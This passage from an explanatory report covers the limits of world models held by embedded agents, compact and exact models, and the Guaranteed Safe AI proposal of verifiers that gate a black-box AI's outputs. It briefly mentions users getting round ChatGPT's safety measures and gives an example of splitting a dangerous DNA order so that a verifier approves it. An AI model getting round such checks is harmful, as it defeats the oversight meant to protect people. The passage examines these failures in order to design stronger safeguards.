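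A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an earlier version of the same material, doubts that an agent smaller than its world must lack an exact model of it, and asks what the argument assumes. Demski and Garrabrant allow for an exception. An agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state, which could take little space to write down, and still be able to work out the consequences only roughly. But a Bayesian agent needs those consequences, because it can't tell how much an observation should count for or against a hypothesis without knowing what probability the hypothesis gave it. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about computing time, since a small agent may be able to write down the true hypothesis but cannot use it as Bayesian reasoning requires.

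The agent's model of itself raises the same issue. A program can use a technique called quining to access its own complete source code, so it can contain a full description of itself. But if it tries to find out what it will do by running a copy of that code, the copy must run another copy, and so on without end.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) shows how a limit on computing time excludes the true world from an inductor's hypotheses. Since nobody can run full Solomonoff induction, a natural remedy considers only programs up to a certain length that take at most $t$ steps between observations. Suppose there are 1,000 such programs and $t$ is a million. Running them all may take the inductor a billion steps per observation. A program that models a world containing the inductor must carry out those steps too, so it exceeds the limit of a million. The inductor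 therefore gives zero probability to every world in which it exists. Raising the limit does not help, because the inductor's running time rises with it.

A program that leaves out the inductor might still predict the same observations, as long as what the inductor sees does not depend on its own computing. Soares describes a game in which an agent's computing does affect what happens to it. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can try to take all ten by opening the box, which requires a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. To play well, the agent has to predict how much heat its own thinking will produce. A model that includes only the agent's observations and actions, and not the physical process of choosing those actions, cannot represent this risk.

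### The big world hypothesis

Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, has its own version of the argument from size, called the big world hypothesis. It holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes from a 2024 paper by Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton. Javed had presented the idea in a talk in March 2023. *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a page about the talk from the Alberta research institute Amii, adds that such an agent therefore cannot represent the best possible way of acting.

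The hypothesis applies to many problems, but not all. Noughts and crosses, for example, has only a few thousand positions, and a cheap phone can store the best move for each. Javed and Sutton expect the hypothesis to keep holding as computing power grows exponentially. This is plausible, partly because the world each agent has to model includes other people's computers, which are also becoming more powerful.

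*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that AI models trained in different ways are converging on a shared representation of reality. If so, an agent trained on enough varied simulations might learn the function that generates the real world. The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because an agent could learn the world's laws and still be far too small to compute what they imply.

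Javed and Sutton's hypothesis implies that an agent with limited memory should keep learning even in a world that never changes. A driver who can remember only twenty streets while crossing a large city, for example, should keep learning new streets and forgetting old ones, because the best twenty to remember change along the way. With unlimited memory, the driver could learn the whole map of an unchanging city once and stop. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the big world hypothesis as one of two common reasons for building agents that never stop learning. The other is that the environment itself changes unpredictably. According to *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), however, training typically ends before an agent goes into use, and its way of acting then stays fixed.

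### An agent as a patch of cells

Earlier studies of this problem usually gave the agent an artificial limit, such as a cap on memory. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the agent's place in the world. Its example world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rule is the same everywhere and fits in a sentence or two, yet patterns in the grid can carry out any computation that a computer can.

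Anyone who knows the rule knows all the laws of this world, but prediction also requires the present colours of many cells. Influences can travel one cell per step, so the colour of a cell $k$ steps from now can depend on a square of $(2k+1)^2$ cells. That is 9 cells for one step, 25 for two and 40,401 for a hundred.

An agent in such a world is a finite group of cells. Some cells receive input from the surroundings, some hold the output, and the rest make up the agent's internal state. The world's rule updates all of them, and learning is a change in the internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the size of this internal state limits the agent's capacity, so the agent cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. With ten internal cells, for example, it has 1,024 possible states. If its input stays the same, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself,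 so it cannot count to 2,000 on its own. A larger agent can count further, but unlike the infinite world around it, it still has a limit.

The agent also observes less than its size suggests. It needs some minimum number of cells to work, so it cannot observe the world one cell at a time, and the world may go through several steps while the agent completes one.

To connect this limit with learning, Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective called interactivity. It measures how much an agent's past helps to predict its future behaviour, meaning its coming inputs and outputs:

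$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}),$$

where $K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour when given the past behaviour. If the future takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch and 200 bits given the past, interactivity is 800. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, since its past says nothing about its future. The highest score an agent can reach rises with its capacity.

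No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so the practical version of the objective uses prediction errors. A predictor inside the agent forecasts the agent's future behaviour. The score is the error the predictor would make if it stopped learning now, minus the error it makes if it keeps learning. For example, if its total error over the next hundred steps would be 50 without further learning and is 20 with it, the score is 30.

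Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that if an agent with this objective stops learning, it does worse than it could. This follows almost directly from the definition, because once the predictor stops learning, the two errors are the same and the score is zero. If the agent instead stops changing how it chooses actions, its behaviour becomes regular enough for a fixed predictor to learn, and the score falls.

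The conclusion therefore depends on the objective. A thermostat does not need to seek experiences it cannot yet predict to keep a room at 20 degrees, and a fixed rule may be enough. Lewandowski and colleagues believe that interactivity measures a general capability to adapt, but they describe this thesis as speculative and philosophical. The limit on capacity, by contrast, applies to any finite agent, whatever its goal.

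They also tested the objective on agents that observed only their own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. To score well, an agent had to produce actions that a learning predictor could predict but a frozen one could not. Agents built from a standard type of deep neural network could not sustain this, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Agents built from networks without the usual nonlinear steps succeeded by producing a slowly changing wave, and scored much higher when they had more layers. An agent's size therefore limits how well it does even when its world consists only of its own behaviour.

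### Whether the unpredictable questions are contrived

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Scientific American that it "always seemed pretty obvious" that being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it, and that Laplace would probably have agreed. One could add that predicting whether a demon will say no has no practical use. Wolpert accepts that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually care about a particular set of quantities. For any single quantity, some possible device can infer it, so the theorem does not show that any particular fact must remain unknown to everyone.

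The result about two devices is harder to dismiss as contrived, because it needs no specially built question. It is about one predictor forecasting what another will say, which happens whenever competitors try to anticipate each other. Predictions also change their own outcomes in ordinary situations. If a trusted analyst announces that a £100 share will rise to £120 next month, investors may buy it at once and push the price to £120 today, so the predicted rise next month doesn't happen. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of a road still under construction. If the builders see the map and are determined to prove it wrong, no map of the route can be right.

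Still, a prediction that affects its own outcome can be correct. Suppose a local paper forecasts that a beach will be $f$ per cent full and, because people avoid crowds, it ends up $80 - 0.6f$ per cent full. If the paper forecasts 20, the beach ends up 68 per cent full, but a forecast of 50 comes true, since $80 - 0.6 \times 50 = 50$. There is always at least one correct forecast if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast and stays between 0 and 100. If the paper can print only "crowded" or "not crowded", and people reliably do the opposite, neither forecast comes true. Laplace's demon has the same problem because it has to answer yes or no. Wolpert also rejects earlier claims that a prediction about someone can never allow for the effect of that person hearing it. Engineers who design adaptive control systems routinely deal with such effects.

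Probabilities can also resolve this kind of contradiction in games. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both wanted to win and could predict each other's moves would face a contradiction like Bob and Alice's. In the game-theoretic solution, each player chooses each move with probability one third. Each can then know the other's strategy exactly, and neither gains by changing their own, but neither can predict the other's next move better than chance.

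This solution gives the players the right probabilities from the start. Explaining how they could learn those probabilities is harder, because if each player tries to learn by simulating the other, they end up in an infinite loop. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that Bayesian agents can include equally powerful Bayesian agents among their hypotheses if all of them can consult a reflective oracle. This imaginary oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it, and answers randomly where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. So being part of the world does not by itself prevent an agent from having the truth among its hypotheses. But as Demski and Garrabrant note, these agents need unlimited processing power.

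Real players have neither an oracle nor unlimited computing power. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* gives the example of poker, where a good player needs a model of the opponent that includes the opponent's model of the player. Each player has to work with a rough, uncertain model, and one who assumes that the opponent is perfectly rational is likely to play badly against the opponent's actual strategy.

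## The position that a finite model can be complete in some sense

People who think a finite model can be complete usually mean something weaker than exact prediction, which the theorems of Legg and Wolpert count against. The laws of the world may be short enough to write down in full. A simple program may be able to learn every sequence a finite universe can produce. A small model may be exactly right about everything one agent can observe.

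### A short program for a large universe

Some intricate things have very short descriptions. A point $c$ in the complex plane belongs to the Mandelbrot set if the values stay bounded when we start from zero and repeatedly square the current value and add $c$. This rule fits on one line, yet the edge of the set shows new detail at every magnification.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that a short program may be enough to describe the whole universe. He imagines a computer with unlimited memory that starts from the laws of physics and simulates all of space and time, including every quantum branch (on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, each possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch). The output would contain every planet, species and book, but the program would only be about as long as the laws, for which Yudkowsky uses a figure of 500 bits.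 The Earth alone would take more bits to describe than the whole universe, because a program that prints only the Earth needs both the laws and directions for finding it. Similarly, one particular swirl in the Mandelbrot set takes more bits to describe than the whole set.

Such a program can also produce something far more capable than its length suggests. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a 400-bit program generates a universe in which a civilisation studies mathematics for trillions of years. The complexity of that universe is, by definition, at most 400 bits. A string of a million random bits is far more complex but cannot do anything. There would still be 400-bit programs whose behaviour the civilisation could not work out, so the example does not conflict with Legg's theorem.

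Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, makes a rougher but more practical estimate. He supposes that the standard model of particle physics, together with gravity, describes everything. Such a simulation of the universe might take a ten-page program, or about 20,000 bytes, and the shortest version perhaps a tenth of that. Ten pages is 160,000 bits, which is far more than 500 bits but only a hundredth the size of a two-megabyte photograph.

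### Whether physicists already know the laws of everyday life

Andrew Dickson, a critic of plans to prove AI systems safe, doubts that anyone has precise enough rules for the physical world. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro replies in *All of Steve_Omohundro's Comments + Replies* that known physics predicts every experiment under ordinary conditions to very high accuracy. He argues that a failed prediction would be the biggest news in physics for 50 years. He gives the example of a disagreement of about 4% over the proton's radius, which led to hundreds of articles before physicists apparently resolved it.

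Omohundro relies on an argument that the physicist Sean Carroll sets out in detail in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). Carroll defends a theory that combines the standard model with general relativity for weak gravity. It is an effective field theory, which means it describes what particles do below some energy without depending on the details of what happens above it. An effective field theory has a stated range, measured by the energy of each particle in a collision. Newton's law of gravity had no stated range, so only observation could show that it needed correcting for Mercury's orbit.

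| | Energy per particle (electron volts) |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | $1.8 \times 10^7$ |
| Carroll's generous limit for everyday life | $10^9$ |
| Energy to which colliders have explored particle collisions | $10^{11}$ |

Everyday life is well inside the tested range, but an unknown particle or force might still affect it. Carroll addresses this possibility with crossing symmetry, a property of these theories. If an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle can annihilate and produce the unknown particle, at a related rate. Colliders should therefore have produced any light particle that matters to ordinary objects. One experiment measured how quickly a particle called the Z boson decays, which depends on how many kinds of light, neutrino-like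 particles it can decay into. The measurement gave $2.984 \pm 0.008$ kinds, close to the three already known.

Any other light particle must interact even more weakly than neutrinos. About $10^{21}$ neutrinos pass through a human body in a lifetime, and roughly one of them interacts with an atom in it. Heavier particles could have escaped detection, but they would have to be too rare to affect ordinary matter. Experiments also show that any new force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre is weaker than gravity, which is already negligible between objects of human size.

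Carroll's argument assumes that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold at everyday energies, and he does not call it a proof. It would not rule out a force that depended on how particles are arranged, and so acted inside a brain but not inside a melon made of the same particles. One commenter in the exchange with Omohundro would bet at high odds that some common experience depends on physics nobody yet understands. Carroll's position is stronger, since he gives specific reasons why such physics would have shown up already.

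Carroll's claim is also limited to one level of description. He says that understanding particles does not help much with psychology or economics, and he does not claim that physics is nearly finished. If he is right, people already have complete laws for a large part of the world. Omohundro's statement that the theory predicts every experiment is true only in the sense that the results follow from the theory, because nobody could do the calculation for most experiments.

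### What a theory of everything needs besides laws

A theory can include the whole truth and still predict nothing. Suppose a string of 365 bits records a town's weather for a year, with 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one. A very short program can print every possible string of this length, including the one that matches next year's weather. But the list has $2^{365}$ entries, so identifying the correct one takes 365 bits, as many as writing out the weather itself.

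Watching the weather does not help predict the next day either. After 100 days, $2^{265}$ entries still match the observed weather, and exactly half of them have rain on day 101. The same holds for any length. A short program can list every $n$-bit string, but picking out the actual one takes $n$ bits.

Hutter makes this point with Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112..., which lists the whole numbers in order. It contains every finite string of digits, including any digital recording of the universe's whole history. A formula for this number is in one sense a perfect theory of everything, but Hutter calls it a "theory of nothing" because finding the recording in the number takes as much information as the recording itself contains.

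Hutter's remedy is to include the observer. On his account, a complete theory has two parts: a program $q$ that generates the universe, and a program $s$ that picks out what one observer sees in it. Among theories that fit the observations so far, he prefers the one with the smallest total,

$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s).$$

For the list of all weather records, $q$ is tiny but $s$ is as long as the data. For an ordinary theory of physics, specifying the location may take very few bits. Hutter estimates that about $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed. Picking out the Sun from a list of them takes about 75 bits, picking out the Earth among eight planets takes another 3, and picking out one person among seven billion takes another 33. The total is about 111 bits, far less than 160,000.

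Quantum randomness makes the total much larger. If a theory gives only probabilities, an exact record of events needs an extra $\log_2(1/P)$ bits, where $P$ is the probability the theory gave them. A detector with an even chance of clicking each second adds 86,400 bits a day. Yudkowsky's program avoids listing these outcomes by generating every branch, but the branch we observe then has to be specified. He accepts that finding the Earth among all the branches would take about as much information as listing the positions of its atoms.

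The extra bits would disappear if quantum randomness were only apparent. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued that a short program generates the seemingly random outcomes, much as a short formula generates the patternless digits of π. As Hutter notes, anyone who found that program could predict every one of them. If the randomness is real, short laws can still be complete as laws, but no short program will output the history that one observer sees.

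### Knowing a rule and affording to run it

Even with the right laws, starting state and location, someone still has to do the calculation. Cellular automata show how much the cost can vary between rules that are equally short. Take a row of cells, each black or white, that all change colour together at every step. Under a rule called Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Writing 1 for black and $\oplus$ for "exactly one of these is 1", the rule for the cell at position $i$ is

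$$x_i(t+1) = x_{i-1}(t) \oplus x_{i+1}(t).$$

To find the cell's colour 1,024 steps from now, the direct method works out every cell that could affect it. This takes $1{,}024^2$ updates, or about a million. But applying the rule twice gives

$$x_i(t+2) = \big(x_{i-2} \oplus x_i\big) \oplus \big(x_i \oplus x_{i+2}\big) = x_{i-2} \oplus x_{i+2},$$

with everything on the right taken at time $t$. The middle cell appears twice and cancels out. Repeating the trick gives the rule for 4 steps, then 8, and so on up to 1,024. The answer depends on just two cells of the present row, those 1,024 places to the left and right.

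Rule 30 is just as easy to state. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. The "at least one" condition prevents the cancellation, so the shortcut fails and the direct method still takes a million updates. Someone who knows Rule 30 and the starting row has an exact model of that small world, but might not be able to compute an answer from it in time.

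Hutter judges whether a theory is complete without considering how much computation it requires. He describes quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, as "computationally a nightmare", but says this does not affect its status as the theory of all electrical, magnetic and chemical processes. That is reasonable for judging whether the laws are complete, but it does not help someone who needs a forecast by a deadline.

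Seth Herd raised this objection with Omohundro. Herd argued that even if everything is calculable in principle, nobody can usefully calculate what a neural network the size of a brain will do far into the future. Omohundro replied that running a simulation is not the only way to learn from a model. For example, a weight of mass $m$ on a frictionless spring of stiffness $k$ has a total energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

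that never changes, where $v$ is its speed and $x$ its distance from the resting point. So $x$ can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of the resting point forever, and nobody has to simulate a single swing. Herd thought it highly unlikely that complex systems built from neural networks allow such neat simplifications. Omohundro's example also gives a limit on where the weight can be, which is less than a prediction of where it will be.

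### A simple predictor for a finite universe

Legg's theorem requires complex predictors only because of sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Bill Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, points out that our universe cannot produce such sequences, since by Lloyd's estimate it has performed at most $10^{120}$ operations. One of Legg's short programs learns every sequence whose $n$th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute, and $2^n$ exceeds $10^{120}$ once $n$ passes 400. Hibbard therefore accepts this program as an elegant universal predictor for the physical world.

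He also admits that it needs too much computing time to run in our universe. It works by running every shorter program, so predicting just the 200th bit would take about $2^{400}$ steps, or $2.6 \times 10^{120}$. That is more operations than the universe has ever performed, and the program would not yet have read 25 bytes of data.

Saying that a predictor "learns" a sequence is also a weaker claim in a finite universe, because every predictor makes only finitely many errors on a sequence that ends. Legg's program doesn't try a hypothesis until it has seen as many bits as the hypothesis is long. If the laws of physics take 160,000 bits, as in Hutter's estimate, the program would first try them after seeing 160,000 bits, and its predictions before then could be poor.

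Hibbard leaves open whether some predictor that our universe has the resources to run could learn every sequence the universe can generate. The construction that defeats any given predictor suggests that none could. If the universe can run a predictor, it can usually also run a second copy that outputs the opposite of each guess. The only exception would be a predictor that used more than half of the universe's resources.

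Hibbard studies this kind of contest as a game in which a predictor tries to match an opponent's next bit and the opponent tries to avoid a match. He proves that for any time limit, some predictor eventually matches every opponent that stays within the limit, and some opponent eventually escapes every predictor that stays within it. In each case, the winner has enough computing power to simulate all its possible rivals.

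He also ran the game with two simple programs, each of which stored its rival's past behaviour in a table. A program's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side ended up with all the memory. The game became stable only when both sides made random moves more often. Even a simple predictor's success therefore depends partly on how much computing power its opponents have.

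### A model that is exact for one agent's observations

An agent does not need a model of things that can never affect what it observes. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) applies this idea to world models used as simulated environments for testing AI agents. The title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which cannot tell that a computer is simulating the world it experiences. A world model's *interface* is the set of probabilities of different observations after each sequence of actions, and it is all that matters to the agent. No agent, however intelligent, can tell apart two world models with the same interface.

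This makes it possible to shrink a model without any loss. Start with a model that remembers every history of actions and observations separately. Then merge two histories $h$ and $h'$ whenever they lead to the same predictions, that is, whenever

$$P(\text{future observations} \mid h, \text{future actions}) = P(\text{future observations} \mid h', \text{future actions})$$

for every possible sequence of future actions. The merged groups are known as causal states. An agent that remembers only the current group can predict just as well as one that remembers everything.

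An engineer who knows the mechanism can also merge its internal states directly. Two states can be merged if, for every action, they give the same probability of each observation and of moving to each merged state. This kind of merging is called bisimulation.

For example, suppose a wheel has 12 numbered slots behind a screen with a small window. Slots 3, 6, 9 and 12 each hold a red ball and the others each hold a white one. A player can move the wheel one slot forward or back, and then sees the colour of the ball in the window but not the slot number. The 12 slots merge into three groups:

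| Group | Slots | After a move forward | After a move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 6, 9, 12 | white, now in B | white, now in C |
| B | 1, 4, 7, 10 | white, now in C | red, now in A |
| C | 2, 5, 8, 11 | red, now in A | white, now in B |

Groups B and C both show a white ball, but they cannot be merged, because a move forward gives white from B and red from C. If the player knows that the wheel starts at slot 12, each of the 1,024 possible histories of ten moves ends in one of these three groups. A model with three states then correctly predicts everything the player will ever see.

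A player who does not know the starting slot needs two more states, which describe what the player knows. At first the wheel could be in any slot, and the chance of red is one third in either direction. If the first ball is white, the wheel is equally likely to be in B or C, and the chance of red is one half. After the next move, the player always knows which group the wheel is in. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging histories in this way gives the smallest model that uses only information from the past, which for this player has five states.

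The three-group model is exact only for this interface. If someone removed the screen and the player could read the slot numbers, the model would fail, and the player would need one that included all 12 slots. An interface also covers only the effects of the agent's listed actions. In Soares's game, an agent that thinks too hard overheats and loses its prizes. The interface leaves out this heat because it comes from the agent's own computing, which is not a listed action.

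Merging histories does not always make a model small. Suppose a machine with two buttons records every press and plays the whole recording back on request. No two histories lead to the same playback, so the model cannot merge any. After ten presses the model needs 1,024 states, and each further press doubles the number. An agent with limited memory could not keep an exact model of this machine for long, even though the machine's rule fits in one sentence.

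### Compact models and interpretable models

Bisimulation merges only states that behave identically, so it can miss other redundancy in a model. Suppose a model has four states, and for every sequence of actions and observations, the fourth state's probability equals the first's plus the second's minus the third's. If the chance of seeing red next is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 from the first three states, it is 0.8 from the fourth. All four states behave differently, so none can be merged, but the fourth is redundant because its predictions can be computed from those of the other three.

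The model can therefore drop the fourth state and represent it by giving the others weights of 1, 1 and −1. The weights add up to 1, as probabilities should, and the predictions about what the agent will observe do not change. But a weight of −1 cannot be a probability. Rosas and colleagues show that allowing negative weights always makes it possible to remove this kind of redundancy and reach the smallest possible number of states. For some interfaces, no model with ordinary probabilities is that small.

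However, the smaller model is opaque. An engineer can run a model with ordinary probabilities many times and follow the hidden state through each run, for example from slot to slot around the wheel. The engineer cannot draw such runs at random from a model with negative weights, because nothing can happen with a probability of −1. The smaller model still gives the right probability for every observation, but it doesn't describe a possible sequence of hidden events that would produce those observations.

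Rosas and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, and that no single world model is best for every purpose. Their theorems establish the claim about size, but the claim about interpretability is less formal. They treat a model as opaque because nobody can sample its hidden states, and they don't measure how well people understand it. An ordinary model with billions of states might be just as hard to understand. The trade-off also doesn't affect every interface, since the three-group wheel has no redundancy of this kind and its smallest model is also easy to read.

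Someone who tests AI agents may also want to run a model backwards to trace how a bad outcome came about. Rosas and colleagues prove that only some models allow this. Their results apply only to models that reproduce an interface perfectly, and they leave to later work the question of how much smaller a model could be if it were allowed some error.

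## The position that an incomplete model can still carry a guarantee

An engineer can prove that a car will stop before it hits a wall without predicting exactly where it will stop. A reliable upper limit on the stopping distance is enough. Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems, using models that leave out most of the world but are right about what they include.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes surrounding an AI with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI, or each output it proposes, and produces either a proof that it satisfies the specification according to the world model or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box because none of its outputs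 takes effect until the verifier has approved it.

They think testing alone is too weak for AI systems that could do serious damage, because testers may miss the inputs that cause trouble. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model "need not be a 'complete' model of the world". In this report's terms, it should be sufficient for a purpose, and how much detail that requires depends on the specification and on where people use the AI. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order and must refuse any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen. Its world model has to relate molecular structure to disease, but it can leave out the weather and the stock market.

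The model can also be much simpler than the AI it helps to check. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, while a program that plays chess well is far more complex. A verifier that contains only the rules can confirm that a move is legal, even if it can't find a good one.

Even so, the definition of a guaranteed safe system is demanding. The world model should cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification, and deciding which effects matter already takes knowledge of the world. Suppose the DNA machine's model covers only one order at a time. A customer could split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces, order them separately and join them at home. The verifier would approve every order with a correct proof, even though the pieces together are dangerous.

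### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it. The last column applies their levels to a self-driving car.

| Level | World model | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | A network trained on recordings of good driving |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next video frame |
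| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes known human-made models seriously | A program that proposes models of traffic, compared with published ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A traffic model in which engineers have checked every cause and effect |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | Limits on stopping distance, derived from the mechanics of brakes and tyres |
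| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | A proof that the software never divides by zero, whatever the sensors report |

A causal model represents what causes what, so it can answer questions about what would happen if someone intervened.

Neither Level 0 nor Level 5 uses a world model. A Level 0 system depends on assumptions that nobody has written down, while a Level 5 proof needs no assumptions about the system's surroundings. Level 5 is the strongest level, but few useful properties hold in every possible world. For example, "the car never hits a pedestrian" fails because in some possible worlds pedestrians fall from the sky.

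Most of the learned world models described so far, such as networks that predict video, belong at Level 1. To reach higher levels, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as probabilistic programs, which are programs that can make random choices. People can read such programs, so they might reach Level 2, Level 3 or possibly Level 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them. The main difficulty would be making the programs predict accurately. A single system can also mix levels. For example, it can have a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it.

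Level 4 relies on Carroll's argument that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday conditions. If he is right, a proof based on those laws applies to the real system, as long as the specification also keeps the system within the conditions where the laws are known to hold. The obstacle is the amount of computation, which Dalrymple and colleagues call immense. They suggest working in stages, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as a collection of molecules, molecules as atoms, and atoms as elementary particles.

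### How a sound abstraction works

A car's braking distance depends on its speed $v$ and on the grip $\mu$ between the tyres and the road. If the grip stays constant, the distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g},$$

where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car needs about 25.5 metres on a dry road with a grip of 0.8, and about 51 metres on a wet one with a grip of 0.4.

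A detailed simulation would need the tyre temperature, the tread depth and the position of every puddle. A simplified model can replace these details with a range of stopping distances, which is 25 to 52 metres for a car travelling at 20 metres per second. If the car's controller always brakes 60 metres from an obstacle, the verifier can prove that the car stops at least 8 metres short.

The range is a sound abstraction of the detailed system if every stop that can actually happen lies inside it. For systems that move step by step, the condition applies to each step. Leaving probabilities aside, let $f(x)$ be the set of states that the detailed system can reach from state $x$ in one step, let $a$ translate detailed states into simplified ones, and let $g$ give the steps that the simplified model allows. The abstraction is sound if

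$$a(f(x)) \subseteq g(a(x)) \quad \text{for every state } x.$$

The simplified model allows every step the detailed system can take from any state, so it also allows every sequence of steps the system can take. If no sequence of steps in the simplified model ends in a crash, no sequence in the detailed system does either.

The verifier can reject a safe controller because the simplified model allows a crash that could never happen. The predicted ranges also tend to widen over time. If the model allows the car in front any speed from 10 to 15 metres per second, the car's possible positions cover 5 metres after one second and 300 metres after a minute.

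*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later post by a co-author of the proposal, draws the same distinction between accuracy and exactness. Its example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model can be right without specifying the exact temperature, and it may not need precise measurements of the system's initial state.

The proof holds only if the range is wide enough. On ice, with a grip of 0.1, the same car needs 204 metres to stop, so the model is unsound there and the proof does not hold. An engineer could extend the range to 205 metres, but then the verifier would reject the controller. The car would have to stay below about 39 km/h to be sure of stopping within 60 metres, even when there is no ice. A better model would include the weather and use a different range for each road condition, but the system would then need a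 way to detect ice.

Good abstractions are easier to find than provably sound ones. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, which the researchers represented with three extra springs. This approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody has proved a limit on the approximation's error.

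### People as a set of possible behaviours

Many world models will have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing things a person might do, without saying how likely each is, and requiring the verifier to prove that the specification holds for all of them.

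Suppose a pedestrian stands 6 metres from the car's path, and the model allows any movement at up to 6 metres per second. The pedestrian cannot reach the path in less than a second, so the verifier can approve driving past if the car will be clear by then. Otherwise the car has to slow down. The proof holds whether the pedestrian waits, runs or changes their mind halfway, so it doesn't depend on predicting the pedestrian's intentions.

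The same approach works for probabilities that nobody knows exactly. In the formal version of the proposal, a world model may return a set of probability distributions for each situation. If the chance that another driver ignores a red light is between 0.1% and 1%, the verifier uses whichever value is worst for safety.

This works well when physical limits keep the set small, as with a pedestrian's running speed. It's harder when the AI communicates with people, because words can lead a person to do almost anything a person can do. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would construct a sound abstraction of human psychology, and another calls it "risible" to claim that sound abstractions can be informative at all.

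### Keeping many theories at once

Learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over many theories. Developers can train neural networks to approximate the distribution, and the approximation should improve with more computation.

If the theories disagree about whether an action is dangerous, the system needs a rule for combining them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A vote could go against that member, so it is safer to listen to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible. Here is an example with three theories:

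| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The products add up to an average risk of about 3.6%. The cautious rule instead picks the theory with the largest product, which is C, and uses its estimate of 60%. If the acceptable risk limit is 5%, averaging permits the action and the cautious rule blocks it.

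Bengio and colleagues prove that once the system has enough data, the cautious estimate stays at least as high as the true risk. The proof assumes that the data are independent draws from a source that never changes, and that the set of theories includes the true one with a starting weight above zero. The proof does not show how much data is enough.

For data that arrive under changing conditions, they use a different rule. The system keeps a list of plausible theories and adopts the highest risk estimate on the list. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. With $\alpha = 0.1$, theory C drops off and the estimate falls to 2%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, C stays on and the estimate is 60%. If

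$$\alpha < \delta \times (\text{starting weight of the true theory}),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory never leaves the list, and the estimate is never too low.

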